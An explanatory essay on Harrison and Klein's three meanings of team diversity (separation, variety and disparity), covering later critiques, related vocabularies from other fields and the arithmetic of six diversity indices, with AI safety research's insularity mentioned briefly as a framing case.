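# Diversity as separation, variety or disparity: measuring differences within teams, with AI safety research as the case

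## The three meanings of diversity in a team

In research on organisations, a team's diversity is the way its members differ on some attribute, such as their opinions, training or pay. Psychologists and management scholars study it to learn when such differences help a team do its work and when they get in the way. In *What's the Difference?*, Harrison and Klein (2007) argued that the word covers three things. Separation means that members hold opposing positions, variety means that they know different kinds of things, and disparity means that they hold unequal amounts of something everybody wants.

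People ask the same question about whole fields of research. To count conference papers, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) defined AI safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems to prevent misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. People dispute the field's make-up because its researchers are few and share funders, offices and friends. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, argues that such a circle can mistake groupthink for truth.

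### Many studies, few firm results

Harrison and Klein were disappointed that research on diversity in organisations was growing fast but its findings were not adding up to consistent conclusions. Their search of two databases found 19 studies for 1988, 45 for 1993, 66 for 1998 and 134 for 2003. Webber and Donahue (2001) combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of their results, and found no dependable effect on performance or cohesion, whether members differed in something close to the task, such as tenure, or something remote from it, such as ethnicity or gender. Jackson, Joshi and Erhardt (2003) reviewed the same literature without pooling the results and found mixed effects for most kinds of difference. Bloom and Michel (2002) likewise reported that wide pay gaps went with good performance in some studies and poor performance in others.

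Most scholars responded by looking for intermediate steps and special conditions. Perhaps diversity helps only on complex tasks, or only after a team has worked together for a while. Harrison and Klein did not object to this, but they suspected a more basic problem. Researchers seldom said what they meant by diversity, and when they did, the definition was thin. One well-known study of top managers defined it as "variation in team members' characteristics". From a definition like that, a reader can work out that everyone in a team with no diversity is the same, but not what the most diverse team looks like. Its members might be spread evenly across the scale, they might be split between the two ends, or one of them might be far above the rest. Researchers can't rank teams from least to most diverse, as they can with cohesion, until they decide which of these teams is the most diverse.

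Harrison and Klein define diversity in general as the distribution of differences among the members of a unit on one common attribute. It describes the team as a whole, so the experience of one person who is unlike their colleagues is a separate subject. Any claim that a team is diverse must also name the attribute, because a team can be diverse in age but uniform in training.

To show how much this leaves open, they described three research teams of eight people, all studying how patients experience treatment in hospitals.

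- **Team S** disagrees about method. Four members revere descriptive, interpretive research and four disparage it.
- **Team V** has eight professions: a psychologist, a human factors engineer, a micro-economist, a sociologist, an anthropologist, a linguist, a hospital administrator and a practising physician.
- **Team D** has one professor, famous for theories of how patients and health workers deal with each other, and seven people on their first piece of behavioural research.

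All three teams are plainly diverse, and few people would expect the same troubles or the same successes from them.

### Separation

Separation is the spread of team members' positions on a single opinion, belief, value or attitude. Neither end of the scale outranks the other. Harrison and Klein's examples include attitudes to a research method, commitment to the organisation and views of how charismatic the leader is.

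A team has no separation when all its members stand at the same point on the line, wherever that point is. It has moderate separation when most members agree and a few do not, or when members are spread evenly from one end to the other. Separation reaches its maximum only when half the team stands at each end, as in Team S. An evenly spread team has less separation than Team S, though it may look more diverse, because nearly everyone has a neighbour who almost agrees with them, and the people in the middle, whom Team S lacks, can talk to both extremes.

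Scholars who study separation usually assume that it is symmetric, meaning that its effects depend on how much team members differ, not on which way they lean. A team that unanimously values interpretive research and a team that unanimously dismisses it both have zero separation, and should be equally harmonious. A team of one sceptic and seven enthusiasts has the same separation as a team of one enthusiast and seven sceptics. The assumption is easy to accept for views on a research method, but harder for commitment to the organisation. Eight people who all care little about their employer may get along well but accomplish little because their commitment is low. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of separation therefore has to account for the team's average as well.

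Why should separation do harm? Part of the argument comes from the psychologist Donn Byrne's work on similarity and attraction. People enjoy the company of those who think as they do, because such company confirms what they already believe. Liking makes trust and cooperation easier. As opinions move apart, the reassurance fades and a colleague's remarks begin to feel like challenges. Once the team has split into two blocs, members turn to their own side for support, and few or none of them keep up ties across the gap. Harrison and Klein accordingly expect low cohesion, more conflict, more people withdrawing and worse performance. (They also note a risk at the comfortable end: people who agree on one matter may assume that they are alike in others.)

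There is decent evidence that people like others more when they agree with them. *Understanding When Similarity-Induced Affective Attraction Predicts Willingness to Affiliate* combines four studies that compared participants' attitudes on a topical issue, such as a tax on junk food, with those of another person. Participants liked the person more when their attitudes were closer, with an average correlation of 0.46 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The four results differed by more than chance would explain, and the plausible range for the average is 0.25 to 0.67. Liking someone who shares a view on junk food also doesn't necessarily mean working well with them for a year.

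A second line of argument does not depend on disagreement. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, based it on experiments with what they called minimal groups. The experimenters sorted people into two groups, supposedly by their performance on a trivial task but really at random. Each participant then divided money between pairs of other people, knowing only their code numbers and groups. The groups had no history and no conflict of interest, and their members never interacted. Participants still favoured their own group, though many also cared about fairness. They even gave their own group less money when doing so would put it further ahead of the other. The favouritism persisted when Billig and Tajfel (1973) told participants outright that the sorting was random.

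Tajfel and Turner explained this through self-esteem. People base part of their self-image on the groups they belong to, and a group looks good only in comparison with another, so its members look for ways to outdo the other group. On this account, the two camps in Team S would compete even over matters unrelated to research methods.

Tajfel and Turner argued against the explanation that participants were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. They said that only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and that this minority did not always act in line with it. They added that a critic would still have to explain why a mere hint of groups prompts people to compete rather than, for instance, cooperate to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. Their reply seems fair, but the size of the effect is less settled. FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect* describes a 2017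 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, covering four decades of these studies, in which the bias varied with the context and with participants' psychology.

However, the experiments are limited as evidence about separation. A boundary between groups set the participants against each other, although they did not differ much on any question. The results therefore support the prediction much better for a team that has already divided into camps than for one whose members' views are spread along a continuum.

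Harrison and Klein also draw on Benjamin Schneider's theory of attraction, selection and attrition. In this theory, people apply to organisations whose staff resemble them, organisations pick applicants who fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. If Schneider is right, Team S will not stay evenly split for long, because members of one camp or the other will leave.

### Variety

Variety is the spread of members across different kinds of knowledge or experience. These kinds have no order, so the difference between a linguist and an economist has no direction, unlike a difference in opinion or pay. Attributes that suit this meaning include academic discipline, functional background (marketing, engineering, finance) and members' outside sources of information.

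A team has no variety when all its members are of one kind, and maximum variety when each is of a different kind, as in Team V. A team of four psychologists, two economists, a linguist and a physician lies in between. In *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, the philosophers and ethicists Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) call this idea egalitarian diversity and, following the sociologist Jay Teachman, give a rule for ordering some of the intermediate cases. For a fixed list of categories, variety is greatest when members are divided equally among them. An equal division among more categories is more diverse than an equal division among fewer, so eight people drawn equally from four disciplines are more varied than eight drawn equally from two.

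The case for variety rests on two older ideas. Donald Campbell, a psychologist, compared the growth of knowledge to evolution. People produce many ideas and keep the ones that work, so a larger and more mixed supply gives them more to choose from. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), argued that a system can cope with a complicated environment only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it meets.

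In Team V, the linguist might notice that doctors and patients mean different things by "comfortable", the economist might ask who pays when a patient stays an extra night, and the physician might know why nobody on the ward has time to talk before ten in the morning. None of them would have made the others' observations, whereas the eighth member of a team of psychologists would mostly repeat what the first seven had noticed. With more explanations available, the team can compare them, throw out the weak ones and combine the rest. *Composition considerations for fluid teams*, a review that adopts Harrison and Klein's three types, lists the expected results as more creativity, better decisions, greater flexibility and more conflict over the task.

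Conflict is thus predicted for variety as well as for separation. It harms Team S, but it is largely how Team V does its work, since the economist and the anthropologist have to argue over what the interviews mean before they can settle on the better reading. Team V also gets the expected benefit only if members say what only they know and their colleagues understand it well enough to use it. A team with eight vocabularies could fail to do either.

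### Disparity

Disparity is inequality among members in a valued resource, such as pay, power or prestige. Its scale is vertical, because everyone would prefer to be at the top. A team has no disparity when all members hold equal amounts, whether large or small. An ordinary hierarchy, with a leader, a few deputies and some junior staff, has moderate disparity. Disparity is greatest when one member has everything and the others have nothing, and Team D comes close to that.

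Direction matters for disparity. Suppose eight people share a bonus pool of $80,000. If one of them takes all of it, disparity is at its maximum. If seven of them take about $11,400 each and the eighth gets nothing, disparity is low, because the seven are equal and none of them stands above the rest. Harrison and Klein use disparity to mean concentration, the extent to which a few members hold what the many lack. If the scale measured opinion instead, a single outlier would produce the same amount of separation at the top as at the bottom.

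Several theories predict that disparity harms teams, though for different reasons. According to theories of distributive justice, people compare what they contribute and receive with what their colleagues contribute and receive, and those who fare worse grow resentful, do less or leave. Tournament theory, from economics, treats high pay and high rank as prizes. Bigger prizes make people compete harder, which can mean working more but also withholding help from rivals. Sociologists of status add that people expect those of high rank to know best, so they defer to them and keep their doubts to themselves.

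In Team D, a novice who spots a mistake in the professor's theory has reason to assume that they are the one who is wrong, and is also competing with six other novices. If the novice says nothing, the team loses information that one of its members had. *Composition considerations for fluid teams* associates disparity with competition inside the team, less input from members, withdrawal and resentful deviance, in which people break rules because they feel wronged.

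However, rivalry and silence may not occur together. Tajfel and Turner observed that low-status groups often show little hostility towards higher-status groups as long as everyone accepts the status order as legitimate, and that conflict revives when the lower group begins to reject its place. They were writing about groups in society, so the observation applies only loosely to a team of eight, but it suggests that novices who think the professor's fame is well earned may defer without resentment, while those who think it undeserved may speak up and fight. Tournament theory also allows for a benefit, since competition for a prize can raise effort. The mixed findings on pay are consistent with competition having both good and bad effects.

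Scholars who study interdisciplinary research use "variety" and "disparity" differently. In *Do synthesis centers synthesize?* and *The mosaic of science*, which concerns research groups in Colombia, variety is the number of categories present, balance or evenness is how equally members or topics fill them, and disparity is how unlike the categories are. By these definitions, a group of physicists and sociologists who all had the same pay and rank would have considerable disparity, although it would have none in Harrison and Klein's sense.

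### The same split, read three ways

The three types of diversity are easiest to tell apart when the distribution stays fixed and only the meaning of the scale changes. In a team of eight with four members at the bottom of the scale and four at the top, 16 of the 28 possible pairs have one member from each end.

If the scale measures opinion, a team of eight split evenly between the two extremes has maximum separation, because no other arrangement puts more than 16 pairs at opposite extremes. If the two positions are disciplines, say four psychologists and four economists, the team has only modest variety, because 16 of its pairs combine different kinds of knowledge, compared with all 28 in Team V. If the scale measures money, four members take $20,000 each from the bonus pool and four take nothing. Disparity is then medium, because the best-paid members each have a quarter of the pool, whereas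 at maximum disparity one member would have all of it.

Other distributions switch ranks in the same way. In the table below, when the attribute is a resource, the bottom of the scale means having none of it.

| Distribution of eight members | Separation, if the attribute is an opinion | Variety, if the attribute is a kind of knowledge | Disparity, if the attribute is a resource |
|---|---|---|---|
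| Four at the bottom, four at the top | Maximum | Modest | Medium |
| One at the top, seven at the bottom | Moderate | Low | Maximum |
| One at the bottom, seven at the top | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Eight different points, evenly spaced | Moderate | Maximum | Medium |

Studies could contradict each other under these conditions, particularly because some attributes, such as age and gender, can plausibly fit more than one type. Imagine a set of teams like Team D in which a university replaces the novices, one at a time, with professors as eminent as the first. Disparity falls with every replacement, but separation rises until the team is half professors and half novices, then falls. Suppose also that novices speak more freely as eminence becomes less concentrated. Between one professor and four, a researcher who treated rank as disparity would report that diversity makes people speak less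 freely, while a researcher who treated it as separation would report the opposite from the same teams.

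## Conceptual arguments for and against three types

### Attributes that fit more than one type

Some attributes are easy to place in Harrison and Klein's typology. Opinions about a research method belong to separation, and bonuses belong to disparity. Many attributes in personnel files are harder to place. Harrison and Klein argue that tenure (how long someone has worked for the organisation) and gender can each fit all three types.

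The eight members of a team might have worked for their company for 1, 2, 3, 4, 21, 22, 23 and 24 years. One researcher might suppose that people who joined at about the same time share an outlook, with newcomers wanting to change how the company works and veterans wanting to leave it alone. Differences in tenure then count as separation, and this team has a lot of it because its members cluster near the two ends of the scale. Another researcher might care about what people have experienced. The veterans remember why a product failed twenty years ago, and the newcomers know how other companies do things, so the differences count as variety. A third might point out that long service brings influence. The veterans hold 90 of the team's 100 years of service, but none has much more than the other three, so the team has only medium disparity.

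Gender raises a further difficulty because, if a study records two genders, separation and variety in a team of eight both peak at four men and four women. A researcher who thinks the men and women hold opposing values will rank teams in the same order as one who thinks they bring different experience. They will disagree only about whether the top-ranked teams should do well or badly. Disparity ranks the teams differently. If men have higher standing in the organisation, it is greatest in a team of one man and seven women and low in a team of one woman and seven men.

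Harrison and Klein recommend checking what an attribute is associated with before choosing a type. A researcher who wants to treat tenure as separation should find out whether teammates who differ in tenure also differ in their beliefs. To treat it as variety, the researcher should check whether those teammates know different things, and to treat it as disparity, whether they differ in rank or influence.

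The check has to compare people within the same team. Suppose a company's oldest department attracts loyal people and keeps them for decades, while its newest department attracts sceptics. Loyalty then rises with tenure across the company, but veterans and newcomers within each department may share the same attitude, in which case their differences in tenure don't indicate separation.

This is good advice, but it won't always identify a single type. Tenure may correlate with both knowledge and rank in the same team, and then the researcher has two types to study, with different predictions. Also, a researcher who has measured beliefs no longer needs tenure as a stand-in for them. The demographic attribute would still matter if people react to the visible difference itself, as the minimal-group experiments suggest they might.

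### Does the scale decide the type?

Steel and colleagues accept Harrison and Klein's variety, under the name egalitarian diversity, but object to how the typology separates it from the other two types. As they read it, variety is for attributes that come in categories, such as religion, while separation and disparity are for attributes that come in amounts. But a researcher can record an attribute such as income either way, in dollars or as low, middle and high. With both scales, the researcher may mean that a group is more diverse when its members are spread more evenly over the range of incomes, so the scale cannot define this idea of diversity.

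They are right about scales, but this weakens the typology less than it seems to. Separation and disparity both use a continuous scale, and Harrison and Klein already distinguish them by whether everybody would prefer to be at the same end. They also accept that tenure can count as variety, although it is measured in years, so the scale alone doesn't determine the type. They can reply to the income example that the researcher has to say what income stands for. If it stands for reward, the most diverse group has one rich member and many poor ones, but if it stands for familiarity with different ways of life, income is an example of variety and the most diverse group has members at every level.

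The reply works as a matter of definition but leaves a practical problem. Harrison and Klein's formulas for variety work only with categories, so a researcher who treats tenure as variety must divide the years into bands, and the result depends on where the boundaries fall. In the team described above, 16 of the 28 pairs differ in category if the bands are ten years wide, and all 28 do if they are one year wide. A researcher may have a good reason for a particular boundary, such as a reorganisation that changed what new staff learned, but that reason has to come from knowledge of the company rather than from the typology.

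Dawson (2011), in *Measurement of work group diversity*, found this problem in two papers from 2009. Kearney and two colleagues theorized that age was a source of different information, which made theirs a theory about variety. They therefore followed Harrison and Klein's recommendation and used Blau's index, a formula for unordered categories. The index does not reflect that a person of 30 is closer in age to a person of 35 than to one of 60. Dawson blames the typology for the mistake because it offered no way to measure variety in a continuous attribute.

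Categories can also be more or less similar to each other, as Steel and colleagues point out. A group with equal numbers of Christians and Jews may seem less diverse than one with equal numbers of Christians and Sikhs, because Christianity has more in common with Judaism than with Sikhism. Steel and colleagues therefore prefer to treat similarity as something researchers can include in several concepts of diversity, not only in separation.

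One of their examples is a well-known model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in which simulated problem-solvers take turns improving a solution until none of them can find a better one. Hong and Page measured a group's diversity both by whether its members' search methods differed and by how little those methods overlapped. Harrison and Klein's variety does not account for the degree of overlap. If a researcher listed the branches of psychology as separate kinds, a team drawn from eight of them would have as much variety as Team V, with its eight professions.

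There is still a reason to keep separation as its own type. If eight people are placed on an opinion scale one unit long, the distances between all pairs add up to 16 when four people are at each end, but only 12 when the eight are evenly spaced. Counting the pairs that differ at all reverses the order, with 16 for the split team and 28 for the evenly spaced one. Taking similarity into account therefore changes the basic idea of diversity. If similarity is given enough weight, the most diverse team is the polarised one, which Harrison and Klein wanted to distinguish from a varied one.

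### Comparing a group with the people outside it

Separation, variety and disparity all depend only on the people in the team. Steel and colleagues contrast such within-group concepts with comparative ones, which require a reference population. They illustrate the contrast by asking whether the crowd at Vancouver's 2017 celebration of Vaisakhi, a Sikh harvest and New Year festival, was religiously diverse. About 50,000 people attended, most of them Sikhs.

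The crowd was not diverse in the egalitarian sense, because nearly everyone was Sikh. But someone might call it diverse because the major Sikh sects of North America attended in their usual proportions. This is representative diversity, the degree to which a group's make-up matches that of a reference population. Someone else might call it diverse because, unlike Canada as a whole, it was not mostly Christian. This is normic diversity, the degree to which a group's members depart from a category that people treat as the norm.

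Normic diversity is odd by Harrison and Klein's standards. A group whose members are all alike can have the maximum amount of it, and a single person can be "diverse", which makes no sense if diversity is a distribution. The norm also need not be the majority. Men may still be the norm in a patriarchal society where women slightly outnumber them.

A team can have normic diversity without disparity, even though social standing helps determine what counts as the norm. If men are the norm, a panel of eight women of equal rank has the highest possible normic diversity in gender, but no disparity in rank and no variety in gender.

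Steel and colleagues describe why someone might want an all-women expert panel on sexual harassment in a field that white men dominate. According to standpoint epistemology, a family of philosophical theories, members of marginalised groups are more likely than members of dominant ones to work out how unjust power operates, though only through critical reflection with others who oppose it. On this view, a group of women would probably produce better proposals than a group of men. The advantage would come from the members' position in society, so the spread of genders within the panel would be the wrong thing to measure.

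Representative diversity gives a body that speaks for the public a better claim to legitimacy, because the body resembles the public. It can also improve accuracy. A journalist who gives equal time to mainstream climate scientists and climate sceptics achieves an even spread of views but gives a false picture of the science. A representative selection would correct this only if the journalist used climate scientists, not the general public, as the reference population.

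People who recruit groups sometimes mix the concepts. The organisers of public discussions about a tissue bank in British Columbia chose participants in roughly the proportions of the Canadian census. But they recruited more than a proportional share of First Nations people and of people with genetic or chronic disabilities, with at least two participants from each group.

The distinction also affects what researchers can infer from data. In a 2009 review, Joshi and Roh reported that an increase in gender diversity was more likely to cause discord in mostly male settings than in balanced ones, and concluded that gender diversity does less harm where the balance is more even. Steel and colleagues point out that this implies a few men joining an overwhelmingly female group should also cause discord, and the data cannot show whether they would. In the mostly male settings, the majority was also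 the socially dominant group, so either the imbalance in numbers or men's social dominance could explain the discord.

This limits the scope of Harrison and Klein's typology but does not refute it, because they set out to define differences among the members of a unit. An employer who promises to hire "diverse candidates" is using the word in the normic sense, and translating the promise into separation, variety or disparity would change its meaning.

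### Dawson's four types

Dawson agrees with Harrison and Klein that diversity is several things, but doesn't want to tie each type to a particular measurement scale. Nationality comes in categories, yet most researchers who study it are interested in how people divide their colleagues into "us" and "them", which is the theory behind separation. Some researchers apply the theory behind variety to values, which are usually measured on a scale, and argue that differences in values make a team think harder about its task.

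In his revised typology, separation is how much team members differ from one another on any attribute, whether it is measured in amounts or categories. Disparity keeps its meaning and still requires an attribute whose values can be ranked, so a team cannot have disparity in nationality.

The larger change is to variety, which Dawson thinks covers two ideas. Suppose one team has two engineers, two accountants and two salespeople, and another has three engineers, an accountant, a salesperson and a lawyer. In both teams, 12 of the 15 possible pairs combine different professions, but the second team has four professions rather than three. Dawson calls the coverage of an attribute its range, which is the number of kinds present for categories and the distance from the lowest member to the highest for amounts. Spread is how equally all possible levels are represented, so it depends on both coverage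 and evenness.

Range and spread can rank two teams in opposite orders. On a seven-point questionnaire item, a team with answers of 1, 1, 4, 7 and 7 has more range than a team with answers of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, because its answers cover the whole scale. The second team has more spread, because it gives five different answers instead of three.

Dividing variety in this way seems useful because range and numbers affect a team through different mechanisms. Range matters when a team only needs somebody who knows what the law allows, since one lawyer is enough. If that lawyer also has to persuade five colleagues who think like engineers, the number of lawyers on the team starts to matter too.

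Extending separation to categories has a drawback, however. Nationalities have no order, so any two different ones count as equally different. Dawson's definition therefore gives a team of eight people from eight countries more separation than a team of four French and four German members. Yet the theory he appeals to concerns people who favour their own group, and nobody in the first team has a compatriot to side with. Harrison and Klein's separation is greatest when a team is split into two equal, opposed blocs. The extended version no longer peaks there, even though camps seem likely to form in such a team.

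Researchers who use the revised types also face the original decision about which type applies. A team split between the two ends of an opinion scale has the maximum separation and the maximum range, but whether to expect quarrels or better decisions still depends on how the researcher thinks the opinions affect the team. Dawson also treats the choice of type as a matter of theory, and he proposes a separate index for each of the 14 workable combinations of type and scale.

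### The same words in other fields

In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) set out the terms variety, balance and disparity, which studies of interdisciplinary research have adopted. Disparity here means how different the categories are from one another. Stirling counts an increase in any of the three, other things being equal, as an increase in diversity.

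Stirling's disparity is roughly the opposite of the similarity that Steel and colleagues discuss. By this standard, a community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Stirling adds that counting types requires first judging how different two things must be to count as separate types, which is also a problem for counting the eight branches of psychology.

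*Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* analyses the effects of Stirling's three properties separately. Van Dam (2019) reports in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* that ecologists call these properties richness, evenness and similarity.

| Idea | Harrison and Klein's term | Stirling's term | Term in ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many kinds are present | None | Variety | Richness |
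| How evenly members divide among the kinds | None | Balance | Evenness |
| Number and evenness combined | Variety | Dual-concept diversity | Often simply "diversity" |
| How unlike the kinds are | None | Disparity | Similarity (its opposite) |
| How unequally members hold a valued resource | Disparity | None | None |

The same formula can also have opposite meanings in the two vocabularies. Harrison and Klein recommend the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, as an index of disparity. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity*, follows a proof that the same coefficient is a perfect indicator of balance. A high Gini coefficient means an uneven distribution, which is more diversity in Harrison and Klein's terms but less in Stirling's. Before comparing studies that report "disparity" or a Gini coefficient, the reader has to find out which vocabulary each one uses.

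### How the types may affect one another

A team can have separation, variety and disparity at once. Harrison and Klein suggested several ways the three might combine, as conjectures for others to test.

Variety may produce separation, because people pick up values along with their training. In Team V, the economist may have learned to distrust anecdotes and the anthropologist to distrust surveys. At first each has something to teach the other, but after a year of arguments they may regard each other as opponents. The team would still have all its kinds of knowledge, but its members would be less willing to share them.

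Disparity, in turn, may keep a team from using its variety. Suppose the physician in Team V also ran the hospital and controlled everyone's funding. The linguist might still notice that doctors and patients use "comfortable" differently but decide not to mention it. The team would score the same on an index of variety, although its members would be using less of what they know.

In the categorisation-elaboration model, which van Knippenberg and colleagues proposed in 2004, the same difference can lead members both to exchange and work through more information and to sort one another into groups. If members then feel their group is under threat, the resulting hostility can hamper the exchange. Dawson sees this as a problem for Harrison and Klein's account, which links variety to information and separation to social groups. The objection seems only partly fair, because Harrison and Klein allow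 an attribute to have several meanings. But their advice to choose one type before measuring is hard to follow when both processes occur in the same team.

Differences in one attribute can also coincide with differences in another. Suppose a team has four psychologists and four economists, and half of the eight members are senior and half junior. If all the psychologists are senior and all the economists junior, 16 of the 28 pairs share neither discipline nor seniority. If each discipline has two seniors and two juniors, only 8 pairs share neither, and each member has something in common with five of the other seven. Both teams are equally diverse in discipline and in seniority, so measuring one attribute at a time would not distinguish them.

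The first team has a faultline, a split that forms when several differences divide a team into the same few subgroups. Lau and Murnighan introduced the idea in 1998 and suggested that strong demographic faultlines threaten cohesion and make consensus harder to reach. In Harrison and Klein's terms, the worst case would be a team whose two disciplines also held opposing values and unequal power, because every dispute about evidence would then also involve values and power.

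Lau and Murnighan assumed that members' opinions were correlated with their demographic characteristics when the team began. *Why do faultlines matter? (2007)* dropped this assumption in a computational model. Its simulated members like those who resemble them and dislike those who do not, and they shift their opinions towards people they like and away from people they dislike. In this model, faultlines could still do harm when demographics and opinions were unrelated at the start.

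If real teams work this way, Harrison and Klein's within-team check can mislead a researcher who makes it too early. In a team's first month, age might be unrelated to opinion, and the researcher would rule out separation. A year later, discussion might have led the older and younger members to opposing opinions, so the researcher would need to repeat the check over time.

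## What the arithmetic of the indices shows

Once researchers have decided what an attribute means in a team, they need an index, a formula that turns the team's distribution on that attribute into one number. Harrison and Klein recommend two for each type of diversity. Researchers can easily pick the wrong one, because all six are zero when everyone in the team is alike and positive when anyone differs. But which team scores as the most diverse depends on the index.

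### The six formulas

In the table, xᵢ is the score of member i, M is the team's mean score, n is the number of members and r is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. The share of members in each category is p, and k is the number of categories.

| Index | Type | Formula | Range | Scale it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (SD) | Separation | √( Σ(xᵢ − M)² / n ) | 0 to r/2 | Equal steps |
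| Mean Euclidean distance | Separation | Σᵢ √( Σⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / n ) / n | 0 to r/√2 | Equal steps |
| Blau's index | Variety | 1 − Σp² | 0 to 1 − 1/k | Categories |
| Entropy (Teachman's index) | Variety | −Σ(p × ln p) | 0 to ln k | Categories |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | Disparity | SD / M | 0 to √(n − 1) | Equal steps and a true zero |
| Gini coefficient | Disparity | ΣᵢΣⱼ abs(xᵢ − xⱼ) / (2n²M) | 0 to 1 − 1/n | Equal steps and a true zero |

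The standard deviation compares each member with the team's mean, while mean Euclidean distance compares members with one another by averaging each person's root-mean-square distance from the whole team. Both need a scale with equal steps, so that the gap between 1 and 2 means as much as the gap between 5 and 6, but the zero can be anywhere.

Blau's index is the probability that two randomly drawn team members belong to different categories, if the same person can be drawn twice. Entropy, a measure from information theory, is how uncertain an observer would be about the category of a randomly chosen member. Neither formula uses any order or distance between the categories.

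The coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient both divide a measure of spread by the mean, so changing the unit, for example from dollars to yen, doesn't affect them. But the division makes sense only if zero means having none of what is being measured, as it does for money and years of service. *diversity-package* (Solanas, Selvam and colleagues, 2015), an add-on for the statistical language R, provides functions for all six indices and sorts them under Harrison and Klein's three headings.

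### Four teams of eight

Suppose there are four teams of eight people, and each person has a score from 0 to 7. The split team has four people at 0 and four at 7, and the even team has one person at each whole number. The one-high team has seven people at 0 and one at 7, and the one-low team has seven at 7 and one at 0.

| Index | Split | Even | One high | One low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD | **3.50** | 2.29 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
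| Mean Euclidean distance | **4.95** | 3.16 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Blau's index | 0.50 | **0.875** | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | **2.08** | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CV | 1.00 | 0.65 | **2.65** | 0.38 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.375 | **0.875** | 0.125 |

The figures for Blau's index and entropy treat every score as a separate category. This is only to allow a comparison.

A different team ranks first on the indices for each type of diversity. The even team ranks first on Blau's index, third on the coefficient of variation and last on the standard deviation.

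The one-high and one-low teams are mirror images with the same gaps between people, so they score the same on the first four indices. The one-high team scores seven times as high on the two disparity indices because these divide by the mean, which is 0.875 for the one-high team and 6.125 for the one-low team.

Both separation indices rank the split team first, but they disagree about which team comes second. The one-high team is slightly more separated than the even team by standard deviation (2.32 against 2.29) but less separated by mean Euclidean distance (2.98 against 3.16). In the one-high team, seven people are each 2.47 from the team as a whole, and the eighth is 6.55 from it. In the even team, the distances run from 2.35 to 4.18. The standard deviation averages the squared distances before taking the root, so one very distant person raises it considerably. Mean Euclidean distance takes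 the root for each person before averaging, which reduces that person's influence. Choosing between the two formulas therefore involves an unstated assumption about whether a lone dissenter divides a team of people more than general scatter does.

Researchers also use the name "mean Euclidean distance" for different formulas, as Dawson found. Dawson points out that on a single attribute the term should mean the average absolute gap between pairs of members. By that definition, the even team scores 3.00 and the one-high team scores 1.75.

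### Why the standard deviation cannot identify polarisation

On this scale, a standard deviation of 3.50 can only come from the split team. But real teams seldom reach the maximum, and below it very different teams can have the same standard deviation. Eight people with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5 form two camps with nobody in between. Eight people with scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 7 are scattered around the middle. Both teams have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of exactly 2. Their mean Euclidean distances are also close, at 2.83 and 2.70. *A measure of group dissimilarity for psychological attributes* (Solanas, Manolov and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work showing that a small dissenting minority, two blocs and a fragmented group can all produce the same standard deviation.

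The standard deviation can even fall as a team polarises. Suppose one camp starts with scores of 0, 0, 2 and 2 and the other with 5, 5, 7 and 7. Each camp then converges on a single score, the first on 1 and the second on 6. Most people would call the team more polarised than before, since the middle is still empty and the members of each camp now agree with each other. But the standard deviation drops from 2.69 to 2.50. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) raises this objection to using the variance, the square of the standard deviation, to measure polarisation in public opinion.

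*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models of how opinions spread and change, deals with the problem by separating two aspects of polarisation, dispersion (how far apart people are) and bimodality (how far they form two clusters). It also describes a measure based on the average distance between two randomly chosen people, with extra weight given to those who share their exact position with many others. An exponent, α, sets the extra weight. With α at 0, the split, even and one-high teams score 3.50, 2.63 and 1.53. With α at 1, they score 1.75, 0.33 and 0.77. The split team scores highest either way, but the even team falls from second to last because no two of its members share a position.

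Measures of bimodality also have faults. The most common measure, Sarle's bimodality coefficient, combines a distribution's lopsidedness with the weight of its tails. In its basic form, without an adjustment for small samples, it gives the top score of 1 to any team whose members occupy only two points, so the one-high team scores the same as the split team. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) tested the coefficient on artificial data and found that it often classifies lopsided distributions with a single peak as strongly bimodal. A balance score can supplement the coefficient by dividing the number of people on the smaller side of the midpoint by the number on the larger side. This separates the split team (1) from the one-high team (0.14), but the even team also scores 1. For a team of eight, printing all eight scores is probably better than summarising them with an index.

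### Dividing by the mean

Harrison and Klein found that many published studies theorised about separation or variety but then used the coefficient of variation, an index of disparity. In their example, two teams both have a standard deviation of 10, but one has a mean of 40 and the other a mean of 20, so their coefficients of variation are 0.25 and 0.50. If the theory is that people quarrel when their positions are far apart, the two teams are equally diverse, because their standard deviations are the same. The second team's coefficient is twice as high only because its mean is lower.

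This was a common mistake. In *The Use and Misuse of the Coefficient of Variation in Organizational Demography*, Sørensen describes a 1998 review of 21 studies of differences in tenure, 16 of which used this index. Researchers who gave a reason usually wanted a measure that did not depend on the scale, and many cited a 1978 article by the sociologist Paul Allison. But Allison was writing about income inequality, where a change of currency should not matter and a gap of $10,000 means less among millionaires. The currency reason does not apply to tenure. Sørensen allows that a two-year spread might matter more in a team averaging five years' service than in one averaging twenty. But that is a guess about how people behave, and a researcher who uses the coefficient of variation assumes it without testing it.

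The coefficient of variation can also change when the differences between people stay the same. Four colleagues with 1, 1, 5 and 5 years of service have a standard deviation of 2 and a coefficient of variation of 0.67. If all four stay for another ten years, the standard deviation is still 2, but the coefficient of variation falls to 0.15.

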